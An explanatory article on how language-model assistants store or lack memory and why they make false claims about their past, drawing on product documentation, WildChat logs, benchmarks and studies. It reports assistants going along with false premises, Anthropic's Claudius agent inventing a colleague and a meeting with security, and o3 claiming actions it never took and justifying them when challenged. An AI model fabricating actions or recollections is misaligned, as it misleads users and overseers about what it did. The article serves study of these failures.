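# False Memories and False Claims about Memory in Language-Model Assistants

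## What an assistant can carry from one conversation to the next

A language-model assistant makes a false claim about memory when it misstates its past or its stored information. It may describe a conversation that never took place, deny having a detail the user supplied two messages earlier, or report saving a note when no note exists.

Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are each built around a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text. The model takes in a passage and produces a continuation piece by piece. The company adds an interface, standing instructions, tools that the model can call and, in most current products, some store of information about the user.

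Users often ask an assistant whether it remembers them. For the same user, the correct answer can be yes in one product and no in another that uses the same model. The model by itself keeps nothing from a conversation, but the software around it may keep a good deal, and how much depends on the company, the subscription, the user's settings and the date.

### Weights, context and memory store

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes two opposite folk theories about what an assistant carries between conversations. In one, the assistant keeps a record that grows with every chat and includes the user's secrets. In the other, the model generates each reply in isolation, and the interface creates only an illusion of continuity. Lin attributes both theories to a failure to distinguish three places that can hold information.

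The weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model continues a text. Lin describes them as a lossy compression of the training data. They encode a great deal about a subject like Paris but normally nothing about the current user. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, and Lin points out that this is all engineers mean when they call a model "stateless". A company may train a later model on its users' chats in a separate, offline process, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* allows for this on personal accounts unless the user switches it off. Models do reproduce some training text word for word, mostly boilerplate and famous passages, so the risk of leakage is real. But because the compression is lossy, the weights are an unreliable source for a detail such as one user's home town.

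The context is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply. It contains the system prompt (the developer's instructions, which sometimes include a description of the assistant's memory), the conversation so far, and anything else the product adds. The software supplies the context for every reply, and an assistant can refer correctly to something from ten messages back because that message is still in it. The context has a maximum size, which a long enough conversation will exceed. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude's software has summarised the earlier messages when a chat approaches the limit since November 2025. Late in a very long chat, the model may therefore have only a paraphrase of how the chat began.

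The memory store is the information a product keeps outside the model, such as notes, summaries, profiles and old chats. This information affects a reply only after the software copies it into the context, so a correct record may be in the company's database but missing from the context when the model replies.

Lin advises asking where the information is stored and under what policy the product reuses it, rather than whether the model remembers. The same advice helps with what assistants say about themselves. An assistant that says "I am a stateless model and cannot recall earlier chats" is right about its weights, but may be wrong overall because the product may store information from those chats and reuse it.

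### One fact in four products

Suppose a user writes "I live in Paris" on a Monday while asking about a tax form. On Thursday, the user opens a new conversation and asks for a quiet restaurant nearby. Whether the assistant suggests one in Paris depends on what the software did between the two conversations.

In a product with no memory, Monday's sentence has no effect on Thursday's conversation. The sentence was in the context on Monday, so every later reply in that conversation could draw on it. On Thursday, the model receives only the system prompt and the question about restaurants. Monday's chat may still exist in the user's sidebar and the company's logs, but the software doesn't copy it into the new context, so a good reply asks which city the user is in.

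Some products let the model save notes for later conversations. ChatGPT's first version of memory worked this way. The software developer Willison (2024) reported in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that OpenAI had added the description of a tool named "bio" to the system prompt. To save a fact, the model writes a message addressed to that tool, such as "User lives in Paris". The software stores these messages and places them in the context of later conversations, so the model receives the list of notes together with the user's question.

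If the model sent no message to the tool during Monday's chat, the store is empty and later conversations have no note to draw on, whatever the chat contains. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a later account of the same feature, acknowledges that the notes depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. A passing remark in a tax question is a weak cue. The notes also went out of date. If a user moves from Paris to Lyon and never mentions it, the store still lists Paris. The note and Monday's chat are separate, so deleting either one leaves the other in place.

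In a product that inserts summaries, the model does not need to save anything on Monday. A background process later goes through the chats and summarises what they reveal about the user. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes an older system of this type, which updated its summary every 24 hours and supplied it to every new conversation outside a "project" (a workspace with a separate memory). OpenAI calls its background process "dreaming". By Thursday the summary probably has a line on where the user lives, but it has none on Monday afternoon, before the process has run. The line might read "based in France", or the process might have left the detail out as too minor. A summary can omit or distort details, but it can also improve on a note because the process can revise it. In OpenAI's example, an entry about an upcoming trip to Singapore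 is changed to describe a past trip once the trip is over.

In 2025, ChatGPT inserted more than a digest. Shlok Khemani, who reverse-engineers such systems, found a list of recent conversations with times, topics and selected messages from the user, but none from the assistant. Willison (2025), in *Claude Memory*, welcomed the omission because it made a model's bad ideas from one chat less likely to spoil the next. But it also meant that the list could show that the user had asked about a tax form without showing what the assistant had answered. If the user then asked "what did you advise me on Monday?", the list didn't contain that advice.

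The remaining design lets the model search the user's old chats. Claude's first memory feature worked this way. Each conversation started with nothing preloaded, and the model had two tools, one to search past conversations and one to fetch the most recent ones. When the model called the search tool, the software copied matching passages into the context. The user could see the call. Willison preferred this to OpenAI's approach because a user could tell when old material entered the conversation.

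On Thursday, though, whether the assistant searches past chats depends heavily on how the request is worded. "Where did I say I live?" clearly calls for a search, but "A quiet restaurant nearby" does not. Without a search, the context does not include Paris, even though a single tool call could retrieve the sentence that mentions it. A search from an ordinary chat also does not cover chats inside projects, and no search covers "incognito" chats, which Claude does not save to the user's history.

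### The products from 2024 to late 2026

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced saved notes on 13 February 2024, as a test with a small portion of users. The company now gives April 2024 as the launch date, and by September 2024 the notes were available to both free and paying users. On 10 April 2025 ChatGPT also began to draw on past chats, at first for Plus and Pro subscribers; free users got a lighter version from June. OpenAI says this first form of what it calls dreaming was never good enough to work without the saved notes. On 4 June 2026 it began to introduce a rebuilt version, designed to serve as the foundation of ChatGPT's memory. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change the same day.

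Anthropic started with search, on 11 August 2025, for its Max, Team and Enterprise plans. Memory summaries followed for Team customers on 11 September, Enterprise customers a week later, individual subscribers from 23 October, and free users in March 2026. On 10 July 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate entries that the model reads and updates during the conversation. Since 25 August, users have been able to read and edit these entries in a list of topics. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. Claude has the new date in the next conversation without being asked to remember it. OpenAI moved from notes written during the chat to a background digest, and Anthropic has made nearly the opposite change.

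In late 2026 both products combine the methods. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and, for some accounts, connected services such as Gmail. It searches the chat history only when the history seems likely to help. Users can open a page that summarises the information ChatGPT has about them, but OpenAI warns that the page may omit details. Where the option is available, they can also go back to the older list of notes.

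Claude's memory is on by default for individual users and off by default for Team and Enterprise organisations. Searching past chats requires a paid plan, so on a free account the assistant can have a note about the user but be unable to look up the chat it came from. By default, Claude saves nothing about health, religion or politics, and it never saves government identity numbers, even on request.

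Private modes differ too. A "temporary" chat in ChatGPT creates no new memories, but it can use existing ones if the user chooses that at the start. The assistant might then correctly greet the user by name and warn that it won't remember the chat later.

### Confabulation and hallucination

Psychologists use the word "confabulation" when a person produces fabricated, distorted or misinterpreted memories without knowing that they are false or intending to deceive. Most known cases follow brain damage or accompany dementia. The accounts are usually coherent, and patients tend to be confident in them even when shown contrary evidence.

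Clinicians commonly distinguish provoked from spontaneous confabulation. Provoked confabulation is a response to a cue, typically a question. For example, a patient with amnesia who is asked about yesterday fills the gap with something plausible. Spontaneous confabulation occurs without a cue. It is rarer, and some patients act on what they have made up. In one study, patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows long alcohol abuse, confabulated when asked about events in their own lives and when asked questions whose proper answer was "I don't know".

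That last finding resembles what happens when a user asks a chatbot about last week's conversation and it describes one, although its context contains nothing from that week. In form, this is a provoked confabulation. An assistant that brings up an imaginary earlier chat unasked is closer to spontaneous confabulation, although it is still replying to a message. Only the output is similar. A patient has a real past that memory has lost or scrambled, and explanations based on frontal lobe damage have no counterpart in a language model.

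Hallucination, the more common word in computing, means false or unsupported content that a model states as fact, such as an invented court case. The term had a more positive sense in computer vision in the 2000s, when "hallucinating" a face meant adding plausible detail to a blurred image. Machine translation researchers later used it for output unrelated to the source sentence, and newspapers began applying it to chatbots after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

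Several computer scientists dislike the term "hallucination". In psychology it means a false perception, and a model that makes up a court case has not misperceived anything. Mary Shaw also objects that calling plain errors hallucinations passes them off as quirks. For these reasons, some writers prefer "confabulation", which means a fluent account that fills a gap without deceit and is closer to what a model produces. But it is also a clinical term, and it can suggest a mind with memories to distort. Critics who want no psychological vocabulary have proposed "undesirable output", which is safe but so broad that it would also cover a rude reply. For errors about the past, "confabulation" is practical because it is narrower than "hallucination". Both terms cover an imaginary conversation, but only "hallucination" covers a wrong boiling point.

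### What the assistant says and what it has

Whether a claim about memory is true depends on what the product holds. The table sets one against the other.

| The assistant's claim | A correct record is in the context or within reach of a search | There is no record | There is a record, and it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I remember that." | Accurate recall | Invented recollection | False record, repeated as fact |
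| "I have no memory of that." | False denial | Accurate answer | False denial of a faulty entry |
| "I have saved that." | Accurate report | False promise | False record |
| "I have deleted that." | False promise | Accurate report | False promise; the faulty entry remains |

An invented recollection is a claim to remember something that did not happen or that the assistant has no access to. For example, a user asks an assistant with no memory store, "Remember the flat you helped me find in Paris?", and the assistant praises the balcony. The accurate answer would have been an abstention, a statement that the available record contains no such conversation.

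An assistant can also falsely deny having information about the user. For example, the note "User lives in Paris" is in the context, but when the user asks whether the assistant knows where they live, it replies that it has no access to personal information. In a product with chat search, the same reply is a false denial if the model didn't run a search and one would have found where the user lives. The reply is accurate in a product that keeps nothing between conversations, so it is often impossible to tell from a transcript alone whether an assistant was wrong about its memory.

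False promises are about what the assistant has done or will do. For example, a user writes, "I've moved to Lyon, please remember that", and the assistant replies that it has made a note, but the model never called the tool that writes notes. The next week, the context still lists Paris as the user's home. An assistant can also falsely report that it deleted something, or promise to save, schedule or delete something later and not do it.

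A false record is an error in the stored information. For example, a user mentions that her sister lives in Paris, and the software records Paris as the user's own home. In a later conversation, the assistant follows that record accurately and recommends a restaurant in Paris, where the user has never lived.

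## Inventing a shared past when nothing is stored

Some users of an assistant without memory write as if it could remember earlier conversations. They refer to yesterday's plan or ask for last week's code. The accurate reply is that the assistant has no access to those conversations. Assistants do say this, but sometimes they go along with the reference instead, and they may also invent details of what happened.

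### How "yesterday" turns into a recollection

Suppose a user opens a new conversation and writes, "Let's go on from yesterday. I now prefer the second route." The product has no memory store, so the model receives only the system prompt and these two sentences.

The message assumes, without asserting it, that a conversation took place yesterday and compared at least two routes. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition. Presuppositions are awkward to reject. Both "yes, let's" and "no, let's do something else today" accept this one. To reject it, a speaker has to set the request aside and talk about the assumption.

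The model's task is to continue the text, and "Great, let's pick up where we left off" fits the message. In written conversations, people who mention an earlier talk have usually had one, and the other person usually goes along. A model trained on such text has presumably seen far more replies that accept the premise than replies that dispute it. Later training can add to the effect. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research on sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and a finding that training on human ratings makes replies more convincing but not more correct. They conclude that an assistant may accommodate a mistaken assumption that it should correct.

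When a user refers to an earlier conversation and nothing is stored, the context contains no evidence against the user's claim, and the weights normally encode nothing about what this user did yesterday. The context is the same whether the product discarded the conversation or it never took place. To reply correctly, the model needs information that earlier conversations do not reach it in this product. The system prompt may include that information. If it doesn't, the model has only what it learned in training about assistants in general, which may describe a different product.

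When a reply begins by accepting the premise, the model continues from those words. After "Great, let's pick up where we left off with the second route", a description of the route fits better than an admission that the model has no route to describe. If the user then asks what the route would cost, the context already contains two messages, one from the user and one from the assistant, that treat yesterday's conversation as real.

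When a user refers to an earlier conversation that the assistant has no access to, going along with the premise is a smaller error than adding details to it. "Sure, let's continue" adds nothing to what the user said. The user may well be right that the conversation took place, in which case the reply misleads only by implying that the assistant has access to it. "Sure, the second route was the one through Dijon, with the cheaper hotel" makes claims that came from neither the user nor any record. Both replies are invented recollections, because both imply that the assistant remembers the conversation. But a user who was there may notice that nobody mentioned Dijon, while "Sure, let's continue" gives the user nothing to check, so the misunderstanding can last until the assistant needs a detail from that conversation.

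An assistant can also avoid the issue by asking "Which route do you mean?" The question makes no false claim and gets the missing information, but the user may still think that the assistant remembers everything except the route.

### Eight conversations from 2023 and 2024

O'Brien and colleagues studied logs from WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations that people had between April 2023 and May 2024 on a free chat page whose configuration is public. Hugging Face hosted the page, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and users agreed to share their transcripts in return for access. The page had no user accounts and sent the model only the current conversation and a few settings, with no tools, so any claim to recall an earlier session was false. The logs are useful for studying the forms this error takes, but the models are now several generations old, so the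 logs can't show how often a current assistant makes it.

The researchers looked for eight things that programmers wrongly expect of chat assistants, including memory of earlier sessions. They started with 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. Two language models in turn screened these for prompts that assumed an ability the assistant lacked, such as opening a web page, running a program or drawing a picture. Removing duplicates and conversations partly in other languages left 754 candidates. At least one researcher read each candidate, and the team confirmed such an assumption in 450. Of these, 221 involved web access and only 8 involved session memory.

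In two of the eight, the assistant corrected the user. One user had forgotten a system message from "earlier" and asked the assistant to repeat it. The assistant replied that each interaction was "stateless" and that the user would need to provide the information again. Another user asked, "do you remember our last convo?" The assistant indicated that it could not, and the user moved on to a new task.

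A third user asked the assistant to redo "the previous programming problem you solved" and to round the answers to dollars and cents. The assistant asked for more detail, which the user supplied, but it never said that it had no memory of the problem. The exchange worked, but the user had no reason to write the request differently next time.

Supplying the missing material does not always help either. One user opened a conversation by pasting in a script that "you and i were working on earlier." When the assistant described the script in general terms, the user objected that they had been working on someone else's code in Google Colab, an online programming environment, and that the assistant had been providing corrections. The user apparently expected the assistant to know the history of this work, but the context contained only the script.

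In the clearest failure, a user said their laptop had just died during a conversation about physics, and the assistant answered, "Would you like to continue our conversation?" O'Brien and colleagues class this as fabricated compliance, their term for replies in which an assistant acts as if it had done, or could do, something it is not equipped to do. The assistant accepted the user's premise and offered to resume a conversation it couldn't retrieve, but it didn't invent any physics. Any false details would have come in its next message, if the user had said yes.

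Eight conversations are too few for a meaningful rate, but the larger groups in the same logs give some idea of when assistants admit a limit. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a program that searched the assistant's messages for first-person statements such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access to". It found at least one in 138 of the 450 conversations, or 30.7%. The share was 62.9% where users asked for images or other non-text output, 35.7% for running code, 25.9% for calculations and 25.3% for web access.

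The researchers think that, among the common misconceptions, assistants refuse least often where compliance is easiest to fake. A text-only assistant can't display a picture, although a few replies linked to pictures that did not exist. It can, however, easily write a plausible summary of a web page it has never opened. In one conversation, the assistant listed "key points" from a page of software documentation, but they described a different method from the one on the page.

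An assistant can fake a memory of an earlier conversation just by writing about it, as it can with a web page. Users are more likely to notice a fake memory, because they took part in the conversation, if it happened, but may not have read the page. They can notice only if the assistant gives details, and they become less able to as their own memory fades.

O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether people repeated the same mistaken request, using scrambled internet addresses as a stand-in for individuals. Web-access requests came from 144 addresses. Of these, 26 (18%) were the source of such requests in more than one conversation, and they accounted for 47% of web-access conversations. The 62 conversations in which people asked for images and other non-text output each came from a different address. Users may learn where the limit is when a request visibly fails, but not when the assistant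 fakes success. The researchers also suggest that people whose requests visibly fail may stop using the service and disappear from the logs, while people who receive a convincing fake have a reason to come back. The logs don't contain enough information to distinguish these explanations, and session memory was too rare to include in the comparison.

The difference in refusal rates partly reflects how the researchers labelled the conversations. For images, code and calculations, they left out conversations in which the user seemed content with a Python program as the answer. Many of those would have contained no refusal, so leaving them out raised the refusal rates for these three groups. The search for set phrases also missed indirect corrections, so 30.7% underestimates how often assistants signalled a limit.

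Eight is also a minimum, because the second screening model discarded about half of the candidates without human review. However, a prompt can presuppose memory even when its author doesn't believe the assistant has any, because people also test assistants to see how they respond. The sample is better suited to studying programming than memory, because it included only conversations with Python code. This excluded nearly everyone returning to a half-written story or a family problem, who is perhaps more likely to appeal to a shared past than someone debugging a script.

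### The shopkeeper and the colleague who did not exist

In the WildChat cases the user brought up the earlier conversation, but a model can also bring one up itself. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. The model, which the staff called Claudius, worked as an agent, acting over a long period through tools. It could search the web, message suppliers and customers, and change prices. It could also keep notes, because the shop's full history would not have fitted into its context.

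On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, the agent Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius replied that it would look for "alternative options for restocking services". In further exchanges overnight, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign the initial contract with Andon Labs.

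The next morning Claudius announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes later described a meeting with security that never took place, in which it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. The agent gave this explanation to the employees and then returned to normal work.

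The episode is closer to spontaneous than to provoked confabulation, since Anthropic's account doesn't mention anyone bringing up Sarah before the agent did. The story also grew when the employee challenged it, possibly for the reason given above for the second route. The context already contained the agent's own statement that it had talked with Sarah, and claiming a visit to sign a contract fit that statement better than a retraction would have. This is only a guess, and Anthropic reports that it does not understand what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. It does mention that parts of the set-up were deceptive. For example, Claudius had been told that it was using email when its messages went through the chat program Slack.

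Unlike the WildChat assistant, Claudius had a memory store, but it still invented past events. The invented meeting with security even appeared in the agent's notes, where the agent could later read it as a record of a real event. Anthropic treats the episode as an example of how unpredictable models can be over long periods of work, but declines to draw general conclusions about AI agents from one case.

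### Questions about events that nobody discussed

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, to measure how often systems invent a past. The system receives a long record of conversations and then answers questions about it, including some about things the record does not contain. In an example from Zhang and Ma's *MEMARENA* (2026), a woman named Alice has mentioned the time of a medical appointment but never its cost. The question "What did Alice say about her appointment cost?" presupposes that she said something, and the correct response is to abstain. Unlike in the WildChat conversations, the system does have a record in these tests, but the record contains nothing about the particular matter in the question.

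Two older benchmarks established this type of question. LoCoMo, from 2024, consists of artificial, dated conversations between pairs of speakers. By Zhang and Ma's count, 1,871 of its 7,512 questions (24.9%) are "adversarial", meaning that the record contains no answer. LongMemEval, from 2025, tests chat assistants and has 30 such questions out of 500, or 6%. A system that never abstains could therefore still score 94% overall on LongMemEval. A high total score is almost no evidence that a system avoids inventing recollections, so readers need the separate score for those 30 questions.

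BEAM is a larger benchmark that Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, built from 100 artificial conversations between a user and an assistant. The conversations run from about 100,000 to 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Each comes with 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities, and abstention is one of the ten. Human annotators broke the ideal answer to each question into separate criteria. A language model acting as judge then gave a response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the score for an ability is the average. (For putting events in order, the researchers used a different measure.)

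The results for the longest conversations show why the abstention score should be read alongside a second number. None of the four models could take in 10 million tokens, so Tavakoli and colleagues gave each model either the most recent part of the conversation that fitted or five passages retrieved by searching all of it. "Finding facts" in the table is what the benchmark calls information extraction.

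| Model, 10-million-token conversations | Abstention | Finding facts | Average of ten abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, recent part only | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.133 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with retrieval | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.211 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, recent part only | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.104 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, with retrieval | 0.700 | 0.375 | 0.249 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, recent part only | 0.750 | 0.075 | 0.122 |
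| Gemini-2.0-flash, with retrieval | 0.650 | 0.275 | 0.216 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, recent part only | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, with retrieval | 0.650 | 0.300 | 0.218 |

When given only the recent part of the conversation, Gemini-2.0-flash and Llama-4-Maverick did equally badly at finding facts, each scoring 0.075. On the questions without an answer, Gemini usually abstained, scoring 0.750, while Llama almost always answered anyway, which is more dangerous for a user. But Gemini's score does not show that it could tell which events were in the conversation, because a model that replies "there is no information about that" to most questions would get the same result. Gemini's scores of zero for summarising and for combining facts would fit that explanation.

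Retrieval gives a more convincing improvement for Llama. Its abstention score rose from 0.050 to 0.700, and its score for finding facts rose from 0.075 to 0.375. Greater reluctance to answer would not by itself have raised both scores.

### Why a system that always abstains can score well

The trade-off is easier to see when a test counts refusals on all its questions, including those that have an answer. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,986 LoCoMo questions, of which 446 have no answer. The paper's memory system, also called REMem, turns conversations into dated summaries and facts that a model can search in several steps. The researchers compared it with two others, Graphiti and Mem0, using GPT-4.1-mini throughout.

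Precision is the share of a system's refusals that were correct. Recall is the share of the 446 unanswerable questions that the system refused. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. The last row of the table gives calculated scores for an imaginary program that refuses every question.

| System | Refusals | Precision | Recall | F1 |
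|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 90 | 40.0% | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| Graphiti | 954 | 38.9% | 83.6% | 53.1% |
| REMem | 344 | 73.3% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| Program that refuses everything | 1,986 | 22.5% | 100% | 36.7% |

Mem0 answered 410 of the 446 unanswerable questions. Graphiti refused most of them, but it also refused about 580 of the 1,540 answerable questions. REMem refused far fewer answerable questions but still answered about 190 unanswerable ones. The comparison's design somewhat favours REMem, because REMem's developers ran the competing systems themselves, using the open-source versions. They also counted a failure to produce any answer as a refusal.

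The imaginary program needs no memory and no language model. It prints "no information available" in response to every question. It is right on all 446 unanswerable questions, so it would rank above all three real systems on a benchmark that reported only those questions. Across all 1,986 questions, its precision is 22.5%, because only 446 of its refusals are correct. Its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.225 × 1 ÷ 1.225, or about 36.7%. That is well above the 13.5% scored by Mem0, which can actually answer questions.

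On BEAM, the same program would score 1 for abstention and presumably 0 for the other nine abilities. Its average of 0.100 would be nearly as high as the 0.104 that Llama-4-Maverick averaged on the longest conversations without retrieval. The program would still be useless to a user, because although it never invents a trip to Dijon, it also can't repeat the train time the user gave it that morning.

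Zhang and Ma designed their test to deal with this problem. They simulated 50 people over 15 days, with conversations among the people and between each person and an assistant. An assistant can draw only on conversations its owner took part in or events its owner could have known about. The test includes both questions with a made-up premise and similar questions about things someone did say, such as the time of Alice's appointment. A fixed rule checks whether the system refused the questions with made-up premises, and a language model compares its answers to the others with the conversation. A system that refuses every question gets zero on the answerable ones.

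The published score combines both kinds of question, however, so a model can still get a respectable score by refusing everything. Zhang and Ma tested five models that anyone can download and that are small enough to run on a personal device. In the set-up without retrieval, each model received only about the last 8,000 tokens of its owner's conversations. Three of the five, all from the Qwen3 family, scored 58.8% on the abstention test, although one of them has about fifty times as many parameters as another. The test has 100 questions with made-up premises, which call for a refusal, and the published percentages fit a total of 170 questions. Refusing all 170 would score 100 ÷ 170, or 58.8%, so these three models very probably refused all or nearly all of them.

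Zhang and Ma used a stricter calculation in a separate test of whether assistants keep secrets. They took the harmonic mean (the same formula as F1) of how often a system withheld protected facts and how often it correctly disclosed permitted ones, so a system that always refuses scores zero. The same calculation on the two halves of the abstention test would also give zero to any model that refused all the questions.

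The test of secrets also shows that a non-answer proves little. Systems seldom revealed a protected fact when the researchers didn't hand them the right conversations, but only 0.6% of the responses that kept the secret were refusals on grounds of permission. In most of the others, the system said it didn't know, gave an irrelevant answer or stated a wrong fact. When the researchers did supply the right conversations, the models revealed the secret in 75% to 99% of cases. Similarly, a system may correctly abstain when asked about an event that never happened only because it can find very little about any event.

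Small changes in the prompt changed the abstention scores substantially. In the main comparison, the software put retrieved passages into JSON, a structured data format, and added general rules about who may receive information, and the five models scored between 17.1% and 52.5%. When Zhang and Ma repeated the test with the same passages as ordinary text and a shorter set of instructions, the scores rose to between 59.2% and 70.8%. On a test of filling in missing words from a conversation, the change of format changed scores by only a few percentage points. An abstention score therefore depends on the model, its instructions and its retrieval software, and may not carry over to another product that uses the same model.

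The amount of retrieved text may also matter. When Zhang and Ma increased the number of passages for one model, Qwen3-8B, from 4 to 32, its overall accuracy on the benchmark rose from 41.0% to 46.2%, but its score on the abstention test fell from 51.8% to 46.5%. That was a single run, and the combined score doesn't show whether the model invented more or answered real questions less well. BEAM has a similar pattern. Tavakoli and colleagues built a system that adds running notes and recent messages to the retrieved passages. With Llama-4-Maverick on conversations of a million tokens, it averaged 0.336 across all ten abilities, against 0.307 for plain retrieval, but scored 0.435 on abstention, against 0.742. One possible explanation is that related material makes a false answer easier to construct. Several passages about Alice's appointment help a model give the right time, but they also contain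 a clinic, a date and a doctor's name from which it could invent a remark about the cost.

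## False accounts of what the model did or thought earlier in a conversation

An assistant can give a false account of a conversation even when the context includes every message. The context doesn't include choices that the assistant claimed to have made but never wrote down, and in many products the software also removes the reasoning behind earlier replies. If a user asks about this missing material, with a question such as "which number were you thinking of?" or "how did you work that out?", the model can still write an answer that fits the rest of the conversation, but neither the user nor the model has a record to check it against.

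### A number that nobody chose

A user asks an assistant to think of a number between 1 and 10 without revealing it, and the assistant replies that it has one in mind. If the model has nowhere private to write, the only record of the choice is that reply, which doesn't include a number. When the user asks whether the number is 4, the model has to answer yes or no from the request, its own reply and the new question.

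*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the same situation in the game of twenty questions. A human player might choose a teapot and check every question against it. According to the paper, a chat assistant doesn't choose an object at the start, but makes up each answer to agree with the earlier ones. If the assistant has said that the object is not alive and is smaller than a car, the object could still be a teapot, a coin or a violin, and each further answer rules out some of the possibilities.

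If a product has a button for regenerating replies, a user can check whether the assistant really chose an object at the start of a guessing game. The user gives up and asks what the object was, and the assistant names a teapot. When the user regenerates the reply, the assistant may name a violin, which fits the earlier answers equally well. An assistant that had settled on a teapot at the start would name it every time.

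Shanahan and colleagues use the game to illustrate how chat assistants work in general. They compare an assistant to an improvising actor who works out the character along the way. A player in this game would say "I've thought of an object", and the model can produce that line whether or not it has selected one. They add that the problem is easy to fix, for example by letting the assistant record an object in a monologue hidden from the user.

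Their paper makes the argument without measurements. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide measurements from 17 models by OpenAI, Meta and other developers in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They tested whether a model can hold something in mind without writing it down, as people do with working memory.

Their first test is the number game. If a model has chosen one number between 1 and 10, exactly one of the ten questions from "Is it 1?" to "Is it 10?" has the answer yes. The researchers asked each question in 200 separate conversations. A model may choose a different number each time, but the shares of yes answers must still add up to 1:

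P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For example, a model that chose 3 in half of the conversations and 7 in the other half would answer yes half the time when asked about either number, and always answer no when asked about any other.

Seven of the 17 models had a total of zero because they answered no to every number in all 2,000 conversations. Each no is probably correct by itself, since a guess at one number out of ten is usually wrong, but together the answers rule out every number the model could have been thinking of. Four more models had totals below 0.05.

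Three models came fairly close to 1: Llama-3.1-8B with 0.98, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.085, and Llama-3.1-405B with 1.195. However, a total near 1 doesn't prove that a model chose a number. When Huang and colleagues changed the range for GPT-4o, its total was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3, where it said yes to most guesses, 2.025 for 1 to 9, and only 0.08 for 1 to 20. The result for 1 to 10 therefore looks like a coincidence. In that range GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of conversations, and people asked to name a number also favour seven.

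The assistant's line about having thought of a number was the same in every conversation, so the researchers apparently wrote it. A model that reasons in writing before it replies had no chance to choose a number at that point. The test shows how models answer when the conversation includes a false statement that they chose a number. It doesn't show that a reasoning model would lose track of a number it had written down.

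### Contradictions and a mind-reading trick

The second test was a version of twenty questions in which every question asked the model to compare its secret object with another one by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. A game lasted up to 250 questions and ended early if no object on the researchers' list fitted all the answers, for example if the model said its object was heavier than an elephant and later said it was lighter than a cat. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o lasted about 75 questions and completed 13.5% of its games.

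A follow-up experiment by Huang and colleagues casts doubt on their view that these failures come mainly from the missing object. They repeated the games with GPT-4o, but told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings of objects by weight, length and so on. It completed 27.5% of the 200 games and contradicted itself in the other 145. Failures in this game can therefore come from mistaken comparisons as well as the lack of a stored choice, so the number game is better evidence that the model has not stored one.

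Their third test is based on a mind-reading trick. The user asks the assistant to think of four numbers in order, repeat them to make a row of eight, and move a few numbers from the front to the end. Whatever the numbers are, the fourth and eighth in the row still match. The assistant is then told to move the first three into the middle, which brings the fourth to the front, and to set that number aside. The matching number is still at the end, and the remaining steps remove all the others, so the last number left must match the one set aside.

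Without written reasoning, most models produced a match in fewer than 6% of 150 attempts, and the best, Llama-3.1-405B, did so in 26%. Among models that reason in writing, DeepSeek-R1 matched the numbers in every attempt, o3-mini in 96.7%, and o4-mini in only 36%.

A model can get a perfect score on this test and still give a false account of the past. The assistant's earlier lines were also fixed here, and none of them included a number. A reasoning model could invent four numbers when it received the last question, carry out all the steps in its reasoning and report the result. The two numbers would then match, but "the number I set aside was 7" would still be false about what happened earlier in the conversation, and the user couldn't tell this from the reply.

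### The laptop that o3 did not have

Reasoning models write out their working before each reply, though the product may hide it from the user. In April 2025 Transluce, a laboratory that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published tests of a pre-release version of one such model, OpenAI's o3. Across more than 1,000 conversations, Transluce found that the model claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken. In 71 transcripts it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside the chat. When users challenged claims like these, the model gave elaborate justifications.

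The 71 transcripts show that fabricating actions was not a rare error in that version of the model. They don't give a rate for ordinary use, because Transluce was looking for fabricated actions.

One of Transluce's hypotheses is that false accounts can arise because the software discards the model's reasoning after each reply. When the user asks about an earlier answer, the model has the answer in its context but not the reasoning that produced it, so it has to reconstruct what it did.

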